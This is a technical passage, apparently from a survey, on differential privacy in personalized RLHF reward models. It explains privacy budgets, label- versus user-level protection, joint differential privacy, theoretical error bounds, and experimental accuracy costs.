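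On a benchmark of personalized questions, P³ scored 7.4% to 9% higher on average than either the server's model without a profile or the device's model alone. It reached 90% to 96% of the quality of the server's model with the whole profile, and the device generated only about 9% of the tokens. Attackers who tried to link users or infer their attributes learned 1.5% to 3.5% more than they would have from the question alone.

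Those figures exclude anything the question itself reveals, which P³ does not hide. The corrections are also unusually clear evidence about the user, because P³'s server wrote the default text and can see each place where the user's version departs from it. An outsider would have to estimate what an assistant would have said to somebody else. A server that handles all of someone's requests could collect these departures for months.

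The researchers also explain that an operator can't solve the problem by scrambling the profile before uploading it, because if the scrambled profile still supports personalized answers, the provider can use it to answer its own questions and learn about the user from the replies. The same argument applies to any user vector on a server that also holds the matching reward model.

LoRe's structure would allow the user's weights to stay on the device, though none of these works tests this. The server could write several answers, score each on the shared basis, and send the answers and scores to the device. The device would combine the scores using the user's weights and show the best answer, which takes only a few multiplications. The device could also fit the weights itself, using basis scores from the server for the answers the user has compared. But if the conversation continued, the device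 would have to send the server the user's chosen answer, and each such choice would reveal that the user's weights favoured that answer over the others.

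## What does differential privacy protect when the output is meant to depend on the user?

Defences such as RAID target chosen traits, and researchers can test them only against the attackers they think of. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from one unit of training data, whatever else the attacker knows. The unit can be one label, one conversation or everything a person contributed. It works by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate.

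### The privacy budget as a bet

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The output is everything the procedure releases, such as the parameters of a reward model. The budget ε limits how much one unit can change the probability of any output, and δ allows a small exception.

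Suppose δ is zero, and an attacker who knows everyone else's data tries to infer whether one person's record was in the training set. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 2,981 for ε = 8.

| Attacker's suspicion beforehand | Highest possible afterwards, ε = 1 | Highest possible afterwards, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
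| 10% | 23.2% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and an actual attack may fall well short of them. But the guarantee at ε = 8 rules out very little, so a developer who uses that budget has to run tests to show that attacks fail.

The definition also limits membership attacks. If the unit is a person, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 1, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. The limit holds for every individual, including people with unusual preferences, whose choices reward models memorize most.

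For a dataset of n people, the exception δ should be far below 1/n, because a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

### Where the noise enters

In the central version of differential privacy, the operator collects the true data and adds noise during training. This protects people from anyone who sees the released model, but not from the operator. In the local version, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the operator never receives the true data. Local noise reduces accuracy much more. If a company counts how many of 10,000 users prefer warm answers, with ε = 1, the standard error from the noise is about 1.4 people in the central version and 96 in the local one.

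*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses central noise. It trains its reward model with DP-SGD, a standard method that, at each training step, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. The noise hides the contribution of any one preference pair.

One approach adds noise only when training the reward model. The system then either computes the policy from the formula for the optimal policy or picks the highest-scoring of several answers from the reference policy. Neither step uses the preference pairs again, so the policy has the same privacy guarantee as the reward model. This property, called post-processing, holds for anything computed from a differentially private output without using the data again. An attacker who works out the reward model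 from the policy therefore learns no more about the training data than the guarantee allows.

If a developer uses the same data again, the privacy budgets add up. Training a reward model with ε = 1 and then a policy on the same pairs with ε = 1 gives a total ε of 2.

Cho and Sun also argue that clipping does less harm to reward models than to policies. DPO's gradient involves dividing by the probability of an answer. When that probability is close to zero, the gradient can be extremely large, and clipping then distorts it. If a reward model trains only its last layer, on feature vectors of length at most L, no gradient is longer than 2L, so clipping at 2L leaves every gradient unchanged.

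Group privacy matters for people who contribute a lot of data, because a guarantee of ε for one unit weakens to kε for k units. If each of a person's 50 comparisons is protected at ε = 1, the person as a whole is protected only at ε = 50, and an attacker's odds can rise by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

### Flipping labels

Randomized response is the simplest way to protect a preference label. The user's device reports the true label with probability

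e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite label otherwise. With ε = 1, it keeps the label with probability 0.73 and flips it with probability 0.27. The first number is e times the second, as the definition allows.

The developer can correct for the flips on average. If 70% of people prefer the detailed answer, about 59% of the reported labels will favour it. The developer can recover the 70% by subtracting 0.27 from 0.59 and dividing by 0.46, the difference between the two probabilities.

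*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when one privacy budget has to cover all of a user's labels. By group privacy, each of m labels gets a budget of ε/m. With 50 labels and ε = 1, each label's budget is 0.02, and the device leaves the label unchanged with probability 0.505. The 70% majority then shows up as 50.2% of the reported labels.

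Suppose an attacker knows that a user chose either the more religious answer in all 50 comparisons or the more secular one in all 50, but not which. If each label has its own privacy budget of 1, about 37 of the reported labels are true, and an attacker who guesses from the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If a single budget of 1 covers all 50 labels, the same guess is right only 53% of the time.

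The guarantee would have allowed 73%, which suggests that flipping labels one by one adds more noise than necessary. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Their alternative leaves the labels unchanged, averages the gradients from each user's comparisons, discards outlying users, and adds noise to the result. The operator sees the true labels, so this is central rather than local differential privacy.

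### One label, one conversation or one person

Cho and Sun illustrate a sensitive record with a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease. The user asks a chatbot about switching to a new drug and mentions a fear of impulse control problems. The conversation contains no name, but the age, job, area and diagnosis together could identify the person. Suppose the user then prefers a frank answer about those problems to a reassuring one. What differential privacy hides depends on the unit:

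| Unit of protection | What the guarantee hides | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One label (label-level) | Which answer the user preferred | The diagnosis and the rest of the text, and the conversation's presence in the training data |
| All of one user's labels | The pattern across the user's choices | The same text, in all of the user's conversations |
| One preference pair (tuple-level) | This conversation, the choice, and whether the pair was in the data | Facts that recur in the user's other conversations, such as the diagnosis |
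| Everything from one user (user-level) | All the user's conversations and choices, and whether the user took part | What the model reveals about people like this user, and anything the system produces for the user personally |

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues for label-level privacy, using the example of a dataset in which the prompts are public Reddit posts and a language model wrote the summaries that annotators compared. Only each annotator's choice is private, and it can still reveal a political stance if the prompt is political. Zhang and colleagues also treat prompts as public, because developers often draw them from existing datasets. In their example of a sensitive label, an investment adviser's choices between recommendations can reveal a strategy and an appetite for risk.

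Label-level privacy also needs less noise than hiding the text as well. In the simple reward model from the last section, a comparison moves the weights along Δ, the difference between the two answers' features, and the choice determines whether they move forwards or backwards. Δ depends only on the text, so noise in that one direction can hide the choice, while hiding the text too requires noise in every direction. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO and get the same effect by randomly rescaling each example's loss.

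Cho and Sun reply that label-level privacy suits annotators who judge someone else's text. An end user writes the prompt, which is often the most sensitive part of the record. Both sides are right about the data they describe, but user-conditioned reward models are mostly trained on people's own conversations, such as those in PRISM.

Even tuple-level privacy is too weak for these models. If the engineer mentions Parkinson's in 50 conversations, hiding any one of them leaves the other 49. User-level privacy is the only option in the table that covers the diagnosis wherever it appears in the training data.

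### Why a personal answer does not fit the definition

User-level privacy conflicts with personalization if the output includes the answers each user receives. Suppose half of users want warm answers and half want brief ones. With ε = 1, a user whose data indicate "warm" can be at most e times as likely to get a warm answer as if their data had indicated "brief". The system can then choose the right style for at most 73% of users on average, the same as randomized response. A smaller ε lowers this limit toward 50%.

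Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, met this problem in game theory. They studied services that recommend an action to each of many players, such as a route to each driver. A useful route reveals where the driver is going, so it cannot be nearly independent of the driver's data. Their solution, joint differential privacy, leaves each person's own output out of the comparison:

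P(M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E) + δ

Here D and D′ differ only in user i's data, and M₋ᵢ is all the outputs the procedure gives to users other than i. The guarantee holds even if all the other users pool their outputs, as long as user i does not make their own output public.

Most such procedures follow the billboard model, which *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes. A server computes shared results with ordinary differential privacy and posts them for everyone to read. Each user then combines the posted results with their own data, without adding noise. Other people see only the posted results and their own data, so the procedure satisfies joint differential privacy.

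In LoRe, the billboard would hold the shared basis V, and each user would fit their weights separately. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) makes the same split between common and personal parameters in a more general setting. VPL's encoder and scoring network could go on the billboard while the comparisons and the user vector stay private. With P-RLHF, releasing the trained model together with its table of user embeddings would break the guarantee.

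*Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) proves that a private billboard must also work for people whose data it did not use, because one newcomer's data would barely have changed the shared results. Someone who keeps their comparisons out of the shared training should therefore get almost the same personalized model as if they had contributed.

### A private film recommender

Matrix factorization offers a worked precedent. A common way to do it, alternating least squares, fits the user vectors while holding the film vectors fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, made this procedure private at the user level:

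1. The server starts with random film vectors, which contain nobody's data.
2. It fits each user's vector to that user's ratings without noise, and shortens any vector that exceeds a length limit.
3. For each film, it computes two sums over the people who rated it and adds random noise to both.
4. It computes a new film vector from the noisy sums and returns to step 2.

The server also limits how many films each user can influence, to 50 in the best version, so no single user can change the sums much.

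Suppose each vector is a single number. The film's number is then the sum of each user's number times their rating, divided by the sum of the users' squared numbers. If users with the numbers 1 and 2 give the film ratings of 2 and 3, the film's number is (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1 + 4) = 8/5, or 1.6. Adding noise of 0.5 to the first sum and −0.2 to the second changes it to 8.5/4.8, or about 1.77. With 1,000 users of each kind, the same noise gives 8,000.5/4,999.8, which is almost exactly 1.6.

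Films with few ratings therefore lose the most accuracy. In the MovieLens 10M dataset, the most popular 20% of films have more than 85% of the ratings. Chien and colleagues learned vectors only for the more popular films and, among those each user had rated, favoured the ones with the fewest ratings overall. A private reward model could similarly lose accuracy on tastes that few people share, because the noise might obscure the directions that represent them.

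At ε = 10, the typical prediction error was 0.854 stars, compared with 0.785 without privacy. At that ε, an attacker's odds can grow about 22,000-fold, so the formal protection in that test was weak.

The guarantee covers the film vectors but not the user vectors, which the server fits without noise. Someone who stole a copy of the user vectors could still run the usual trait classifier on them.

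### From films to text

A film recommender has a fixed catalogue, but a reward model has to score answers it has never seen. Jain, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, handle such items by describing each one with a list of d features, x. User j's prediction depends on

x · U · vⱼ

where U is a shared matrix with k columns and vⱼ holds the user's k weights. This is LoRe's formula in different letters. The method is for users who have too little data to learn d weights each, but enough to learn k once they have U. In LoRe, d is 4,096 and k is small.

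The procedure alternates between fitting the users' weights and updating U with added noise. Each round uses a different group of users, so the total privacy budget is not the sum of the rounds' budgets. Each user fits their weights on one part of their data and uses another part to help update U. At the end, the server sends U to all users, who then fit their own final weights.

Jain and colleagues warn that the effects of noise can compound, because a less accurate U leads to worse personal weights, which make the next version of U less accurate too. They prove that the procedure still reaches a good solution when the task is to predict a number and the features follow a normal distribution, and test it on synthetic data. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) extends the accuracy guarantees to a wider class of user data.

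The same alternating method should work for choices between answers, because fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a convex problem when either U or the weights are fixed, and existing private algorithms handle such problems well. But neither Chien and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues trained a reward model. How many users and comparisons the method would need is a separate question.

### Leaks outside the guarantee

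Salha-Galvan and Xu warn against assuming that a system protects the user's privacy because its model is differentially private. The gap between model privacy and system privacy is especially large under joint differential privacy, which deliberately exempts the output that contains the most information about each user.

Differential privacy also permits inferences from patterns in the population. A privately trained model could still reveal the percentages in the last section's example, which let an attacker guess someone's group from their taste for warm or brief answers. One person's data has almost no effect on those percentages, so the guarantee holds. The same is true of a classifier that learns to predict a trait from people who disclosed it. Most of the attribute inference attacks on recommenders would therefore remain possible.

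In *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier private recommenders for this gap. Their system adds noise to users' stated traits before the recommender uses them, and again during training. This makes the recommendations depend less on someone's stated gender. But the recommender still uses the person's ratings, which can reveal gender by themselves.

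Noise in training also does nothing for a profile that the system adds to the prompt later. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, apply local differential privacy at that point. In one example, a user shares their language and occupation with a chatbot but withholds their work history and degree. Software on the user's side replaces each withheld fact with a category from a public list. It picks category y with probability proportional to

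exp(εᵢ · s(y) / 2)

where εᵢ is the budget for that fact and s(y), between 0 and 1, measures how close the category is to the truth. Every category remains possible, so none proves what the true value was. In one test, the method turned a master's degree into a bachelor's and internships in cultural projects into clerical work.

The guarantee treats everything the user shares as already known. The shared occupation in this example, "cultural project manager", hints at the withheld internships. One version of the method therefore replaces the occupation with "Managers", but the formal guarantee doesn't cover this step. That version preserved 89% of the facts users wanted to share, compared with 98% for a simpler one. The example used a total budget of 64, which allows the odds to grow by a 28-digit factor, so the evidence for protection at that level has to come from tests, where measured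 disclosure stayed at or below 35% at every budget.

Outsiders who see personalized answers are the hardest case. Kearns and colleagues' guarantee requires that people keep their own outputs private, but an assistant shows its user's outputs to others whenever it writes to a hotel or a coworker. No amount of noise in the shared basis limits what a hotel can learn from the assistant's message.

The ideal policy has its own limit on leakage because its formula, π₀ · exp(η · r), closely resembles the rule for picking categories. One answer drawn from this policy satisfies local differential privacy with ε = 2ηB if a user's data affect the answer only through the reward and no two users' rewards for the same answer differ by more than B. If η and B are both 1, the total ε is 2 for one answer and 32 for sixteen, the number of follow-up requests UMPeek could send.

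## How does the cost of privacy grow with users, comparisons and model size?

Theorems about private preference learning give the error as a formula in the number of people, comparisons and features. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they cannot predict the accuracy of a particular system. They do show how accuracy improves as a developer collects more data and how it declines with a smaller ε.

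### From estimation error to wrong rankings

Most of the theorems concern a linear reward model. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of d features, φ(x, a), and training fits only the d weights θ that combine them:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ

So d is the size of the trained part, not of the whole language model. In LoRe's experiments, the frozen part produced 4,096 features. If n people each label m comparisons, there are N = nm comparisons in total. The theorems assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with some true weights θ*. The estimation error is the distance between the fitted weights and θ*.

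Suppose no feature vector is longer than 1. Two answers' vectors then differ by at most 2, so an estimation error of 0.1 changes the gap between their scores by at most 0.2. The model can rank two answers in the wrong order only if their true scores differ by 0.2 or less, in which case people would pick the better one at most 55% of the time.

Small errors therefore matter only when answers are nearly equally good. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a stronger result for a fixed list of prompts and answers with a single best answer to each prompt. The expected reward lost through wrong picks falls exponentially as N grows, at a rate that depends on the square of the gap between the best answer and its rivals. If the gaps halve, the developer needs four times as many comparisons. Adding central noise to hide single labels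 does not change the order of this rate once the dataset is large enough. A chatbot can write many answers of nearly equal quality, for which the rate is very slow, though a wrong pick among them also loses little reward.

### The price of hiding one label

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out the cost of label-level privacy. In the local version, where each person's device randomly flips the label, the error is at most of order

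(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) · √(d/N)

Without privacy, the error would be √(d/N), so flipping adds an error of order √(d/N) / (e^ε − 1). These rates weight each error by its effect on comparisons like those in the data. In the unweighted Euclidean norm, the error is about √d times larger.

At ε = 1, the first factor is 2.16, so the developer needs about 4.7 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as without privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 20, and the developer needs 400 times as many labels. At ε = 8, the developer needs almost no extra labels. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that no locally private method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, although that constant grows exponentially with the largest score the model allows.

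In the central version, where the operator sees the true labels and adds noise during training, the extra error is only of order poly(d)/(εN), where poly(d) is some power of d. It shrinks in proportion to N, while the local cost shrinks in proportion to √N. The last section's example, counting how many people prefer warm answers at ε = 1, shows why. The table gives typical errors in percentage points when about half of people do:

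| People | Sampling error without privacy | Added by local noise | Added by central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.00014 |

Local noise is added once per person, so it averages out at the same rate as sampling error and stays about twice as large as that error however many people take part. Central noise is added only once, with a typical size of 1.4 people, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as more people take part.

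Privacy adds more error for larger models in both versions. To keep √(d/N) constant, a developer who uses ten times as many features needs ten times as many labels. In the central version, nobody knows exactly how much error privacy must add. The best method that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse adds error of order d√d/(εN), while the lower bound they prove is of order √d/(εN). The two differ by a factor of d, which is 4,096 for a model with 4,096 features.

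*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) extends the local results beyond linear models. Its bound replaces d with the logarithm of the number of policies that training could choose from. The paper also shows that maximum likelihood is near-optimal as long as the model allows for the flipped labels. For example, if the model gives a choice a probability of 0.9 and devices leave 73% of labels unflipped, it should predict that the choice will be reported 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 68% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues had been able to prove only a weaker guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood on flipped labels, and none at small ε, so they designed a special training objective.

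### Why extra labels can hurt

The picture changes when one privacy budget has to cover everything a person chose. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on user-level privacy, give each of a user's m labels a budget of ε/m. Leaving out the dependence on d, the bound for randomized response becomes

(e^(ε/m) + 1) / (e^(ε/m) − 1) · 1/√(nm)

At ε = 1, the error bound is 2.16/√n with one label per user, 6.3/√n with ten and 14.1/√n with fifty. It gets worse with more labels per user because splitting the privacy budget among m labels cuts the signal in each one by a factor of about m, while averaging them recovers only a factor of √m. According to this bound, a developer with 50 labels per person would do better to keep only one, chosen at random, because using all 50 would require about 43 times as many people to reach the same error.

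Splitting the budget also increases the damage an attacker can do by corrupting labels. Weng and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts a share α of them. Corruption before the flipping adds an error of order α, while corruption afterwards adds that error multiplied by the factor from the local bound. With a budget of 1 spread over 50 labels, that factor is 100, so corrupting 1% of the reported labels could be enough to ruin the estimate.

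Central noise removes the penalty for extra labels. With nm labels and a budget of ε/m for each, the privacy cost in Chowdhury and colleagues' central bound is proportional to 1/((ε/m) · nm) = 1/(εn), which does not depend on m. Extra labels become an advantage in Zhang and colleagues' own method from the last section, AUP-RLHF, which averages within each user first. In each training step, it does the following:

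1. It averages the gradients from each user's comparisons, which gives one vector per user.
2. It checks, with some noise, that most of these vectors lie within a distance τ of one another, and stops if they do not.
3. It drops users whose vectors lie far from the rest.
4. It averages the remaining vectors and adds noise in proportion to τ.

Because the remaining vectors are close together, replacing one user can move the overall average only by about τ/n. τ can shrink as 1/√m, because a user's average varies less when it covers more comparisons. Suppose a warm choice counts as +1 and a brief one as −1, and everyone chooses warm 60% of the time. Users' averages then typically differ from the common value of 0.2 by about 0.25 with 15 comparisons and 0.065 with 225.

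In the introduction to their work, Zhang and colleagues state an upper bound on AUP-RLHF's error of order d√d/(√m · nε). This cannot be right for large n, because they also prove that every user-level private method has an error of at least order

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · nε)

The first term is the ordinary statistical error, which exists without any privacy. With 100 features, 10,000 users, 50 comparisons each and ε = 1, the quoted upper bound is 0.014 and the lower bound is 0.14. The contradiction appears whenever n exceeds about d/ε². The full theorem keeps the missing term, and under the same assumptions it gives

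d/√(nm) + d√d/(√m · nε)

The slip is therefore in how they summarize the result and not in the result itself. The next table compares the two methods for the same 100 features, 10,000 users and budget of 1, again without constants or logarithms:

| Labels per user | Randomized response | AUP-RLHF, full bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 0.16 |

Fifty labels multiply the first error by 6.5 and divide the second by 7.

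### Noise in the reward model alone

Cho and Sun measure a different quantity, the reward that the final policy loses compared with the ideal policy, after subtracting the penalty for drift. This loss grows with the square of the estimation error, so the rates are squared as well. When only the reward model is private, and the protection covers whole preference pairs, the loss is at most of order

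ηd/N + ηd/(N²ε²)

The first term is present even without privacy. The second is the entire cost of privacy, since deriving the policy from the private reward model adds no further privacy cost. If the developer instead trained the reward model on half the pairs and the policy on the other half, the first term would double and the second would quadruple, even before counting errors from the policy's own noisy training. Both terms grow with η, since a policy that follows the scores more closely also follows their errors more closely.

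The two terms are equal at N = 1/ε², which is only 100 pairs at ε = 0.1. That looks like too few, and much of the reason is a hidden constant, λ, which Cho and Sun treat as fixed. It measures how much the compared answers differ along the direction in which they differ least. If no feature vector is longer than L, λ is at most 4L²/d for a model with d features, so it has to shrink as the model gains features.

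The theorem also requires N to be at least (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ), where ρ is the permitted chance of failure. For 4,096 features and ρ = 5%, this is at least 370,000 pairs, more than the memorization study's PRISM and Community Alignment data combined. The ordinary and privacy terms in Chowdhury and colleagues' central bound are equal at about d/ε² comparisons, or 410,000 for this model at ε = 0.1, which is a safer figure for planning.

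Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound for every method that protects whole pairs. In the worst case, the loss is at least of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

- d/N
- the smaller of 1/(Nε) and d/(N²ε²)

The proof compares two populations that agree about everything except the best answer to one rare kind of prompt. Few records show this difference, and privacy limits how much each one can affect the result, so a private method cannot reliably tell the populations apart.

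When the number of pairs is between d/ε and 1/ε², this minimum matches the upper bound, so privacy is the main source of loss and no method can avoid that loss. But this range exists only if ε is below 1/d, which is 0.00024 for 4,096 features. At ordinary privacy budgets, the lower bound reduces to d/N, the loss without privacy. The bound therefore doesn't show whether privacy must noticeably increase the loss for a model of realistic size.

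### When people want different things

All the theorems so far assume that everyone shares one θ*. More data brings a private model closer to the best single compromise, but the bounds don't include the gap between that compromise and what each person wants, which no amount of data reduces.

AUP-RLHF can stop training on such a population, because the check in step 2 requires the average user to be close to about 80% of the users in the batch. Suppose some users choose warm answers 60% of the time and the others 40%. With enough comparisons, their averages gather around 0.2 and −0.2, and further comparisons don't close the gap of 0.4. If the groups make up 70% and 30% of users, and each user is close only to others in the same group, the average user is close to only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the batch, so training stops.

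If the groups make up 95% and 5%, the figure is 90.5% and training continues. Step 3 then removes the whole minority, because it drops anyone who is close to fewer than half of the batch. A larger τ would keep both groups but require more noise.

*Private Model Personalization Revisited* does cover users who differ. Each user has k personal weights on a shared basis with k directions, as in LoRe, and the guarantee protects everything a user contributed to the basis. The task is to predict a number, not a choice between answers. Up to constants and logarithms, the average squared error above that of the true basis and weights is at most

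d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m

The first term comes from the noise in the basis, the second from having limited data to learn the basis, and the third from having limited data on each user. Here are the values for a model of LoRe's width, with 4,096 features, five directions, 15 comparisons per user and ε = 1:

| Users | Noise in the basis | Limited data for the basis | Limited data on each user |
|---|---|---|---|
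| 1,000 | 84 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.027 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.0084 | 0.0027 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000084 | 0.00027 | 0.33 |

With about as many users as PRISM has, noise would overwhelm the basis, but with 100,000 users it would have almost no effect. Adding users does not improve the last column, because where one person stands on each direction cannot be learned from other people's data. Only more comparisons from that person, or fewer directions, would help.

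The table's figures for the private basis are optimistic because both terms contain a factor of 1/σ⁴, which the table sets to 1. Here σ measures how much weight users place on the least-used direction, and halving it multiplies both terms by 16. If real users barely differ from the population, as the results on PRISM and Community Alignment suggest, σ could be small and both terms much larger than the table shows.

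The method also needs fresh comparisons from each user in every round. With 15 comparisons and two rounds, each batch could hold only three, which is too few to determine five weights. The noise term is still about dk times smaller than in Jain and colleagues' earlier theorem, or roughly 20,000 times smaller here.

For yes-or-no labels, which are closer to preferences, *Private Model Personalization Revisited* proves a bound that does not depend on d. The bound is achievable in principle, but the paper does not give an efficient algorithm for achieving it.

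### Publishing one person's weights

The last theorem holds only if users do not share their final weights. Suppose a service wants to release the share of comparisons in which a user chose the warmer answer. A standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1.41/ε times the largest shift that one change in the protected data can cause. With 15 labels, that shift is 1/15 if the guarantee covers one label, but 1 if it covers everything the user chose, because the share could then move from 0 to 1.

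| Comparisons | Sampling error | Noise that hides one label, ε = 1 | Noise that hides all the user's labels, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.094 | 1.41 |
| 225 | 0.033 | 0.0063 | 1.41 |

Noise of 1.41 makes a number between 0 and 1 almost useless, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce the noise. Because the number describes only one user, the noise has to cover the whole range of possible tastes. To reduce the noise to the sampling error from 15 comparisons, ε would have to be about 11, at which an attacker's odds can grow 60,000-fold. Releasing five such numbers with the same noise would require five times that ε.

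A better mechanism for the release could not help, because the limit of 73% at ε = 1 from the last section applies to any service that uses the result to choose between warm and brief answers. Protecting each label separately at ε = 1 allows useful accuracy, but by group privacy the 15 labels together are then protected only at ε = 15, which lets the odds grow by a factor of more than three million.

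Developers can avoid this noise by leaving the weights with the user, but they still have to decide how much of the model should be personal. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* studies this choice under joint differential privacy. Personal parameters have to be fitted to each user's own data, so making all 4,096 weights personal would remove the need for noise but would mean fitting them to 15 comparisons.

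## How much accuracy has private preference learning lost in experiments?

The measured losses range from about one percentage point of accuracy to most of what the model would otherwise have learned. They are smallest in experiments that hide only single labels, and usually larger in those that hide whole preference pairs or everything a user chose.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

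Most of the experiments use DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter.
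4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No example can then add more than 1 to the length of the total, so noise of similar size can hide it. Software tracks the privacy loss over all the steps and sets σ to meet the target ε.

The noise affects every trainable parameter, so it harms large models more. With C and σ both equal to 1 and a batch of 64, the averaged gradient has length at most 1. The noise typically has length √d/64, where d is the number of trainable parameters, which is about 0.7 for 2,049 parameters, 5 for 102,400 and 860 for three billion. Noise in random directions partly cancels over many steps, but models with few trainable parameters still have a clear advantage.

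*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports better results with a noisy version of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

### First steps

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) applied DP-SGD to all three stages of RLHF, which are fine-tuning on example answers, training the reward model and training the policy with PPO. Each stage used different people's data, so the privacy budgets did not have to be added together. If the reward model had not been private, its scores would have made every PPO update depend on the whole preference dataset, which would have invalidated the privacy calculation for the PPO stage.

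In Wu and colleagues' best-documented test, GPT-2 models learned to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a ready-made sentiment classifier, not human preferences. Without privacy, GPT-2 Large earned an average reward of 3.32, up from −0.24 before training. It earned 3.20 at ε = 4 but only 0.71 at ε = 1. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models typically offer a better trade-off, but at ε = 1 the largest model did worse than both GPT-2 Medium (2.39) and the smallest model (1.47).

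Later work often protects only the labels. PROPS, which Teku and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains in several stages. Zhang and colleagues describe it as combining randomized response with labels from the model trained in earlier stages.

### A private reward model that chooses among drafts

Cho and Sun tested their private reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations, with 32,000 preference pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. They froze the language model Gemma-2B-IT and trained only the 2,049 parameters that turn its internal features into a score. Each privacy guarantee covered a whole preference pair, including the text. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2.

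Cho and Sun compared this with two methods that add noise to the policy itself. Private DPO scored about 52%, and a two-stage method with a private reward model and a private policy scored about 53%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. They judged the policies by whether they gave the preferred answer a higher total probability, a measure that favours short answers and depends heavily on how the policy behaved before training. The policies also had 102,400 trainable parameters.

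The experiment has no score for a model trained without noise, so it does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy. Cho and Sun attribute the small improvement between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 to the limits of the frozen features. If they are right, removing the noise entirely would not have raised the score much further.

Cho and Sun's design also makes it less likely that privacy noise will make the chatbot worse than the reference policy. Noise in a policy's parameters can damage the answers it writes, but in their system the reference policy writes several answers as usual and the private reward model only picks one. If its scores were random, users would see a random answer from the reference policy, as they would have without the reward model.

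This is not guaranteed, because the noise stays in the reward model after training. An unlucky draw could make the model consistently give higher scores to colder or less accurate answers. Cho and Sun measured this risk in simulations with ε = 1 by counting how often the resulting policy was worse than the reference policy, after subtracting the penalty for drift. With a strong drift penalty (η = 0.5), their method fell below the reference policy in 26 of 30 runs with 100 comparisons, but in only 2 of 30 with 1,000. Private DPO fell below it in every run at both sizes. With a weak penalty (η = 2) and 100 comparisons, however, private DPO fell below it in 9 runs and their method in 24, because a higher η also amplifies errors in the scores.

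The system's answers also depend on the drafts the reference policy generates. When a user asked for a businessman's phone number and there were two or four drafts to choose from, the reward model trained at ε = 1 selected one that gave an invented number. With eight or more drafts, it selected a refusal, which was the kind of answer the human label favoured.

### Hiding only the label

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO, their private version of DPO, on 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. Ordinary randomized response flips some labels, which weakens the average update. If a label would move the policy by 0.5 toward the preferred answer, randomized response at ε = 1 moves it by 0.5 with probability 0.73 and by −0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.23. PrivDPO enlarges the moves to 1.08 and −1.08, so the average is still 0.5.

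Developers often fine-tune a model on only the preferred answers before DPO, which can also leak the labels. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tuned on both answers equally. They also used each pair only once, because every further pass would add to the total ε.

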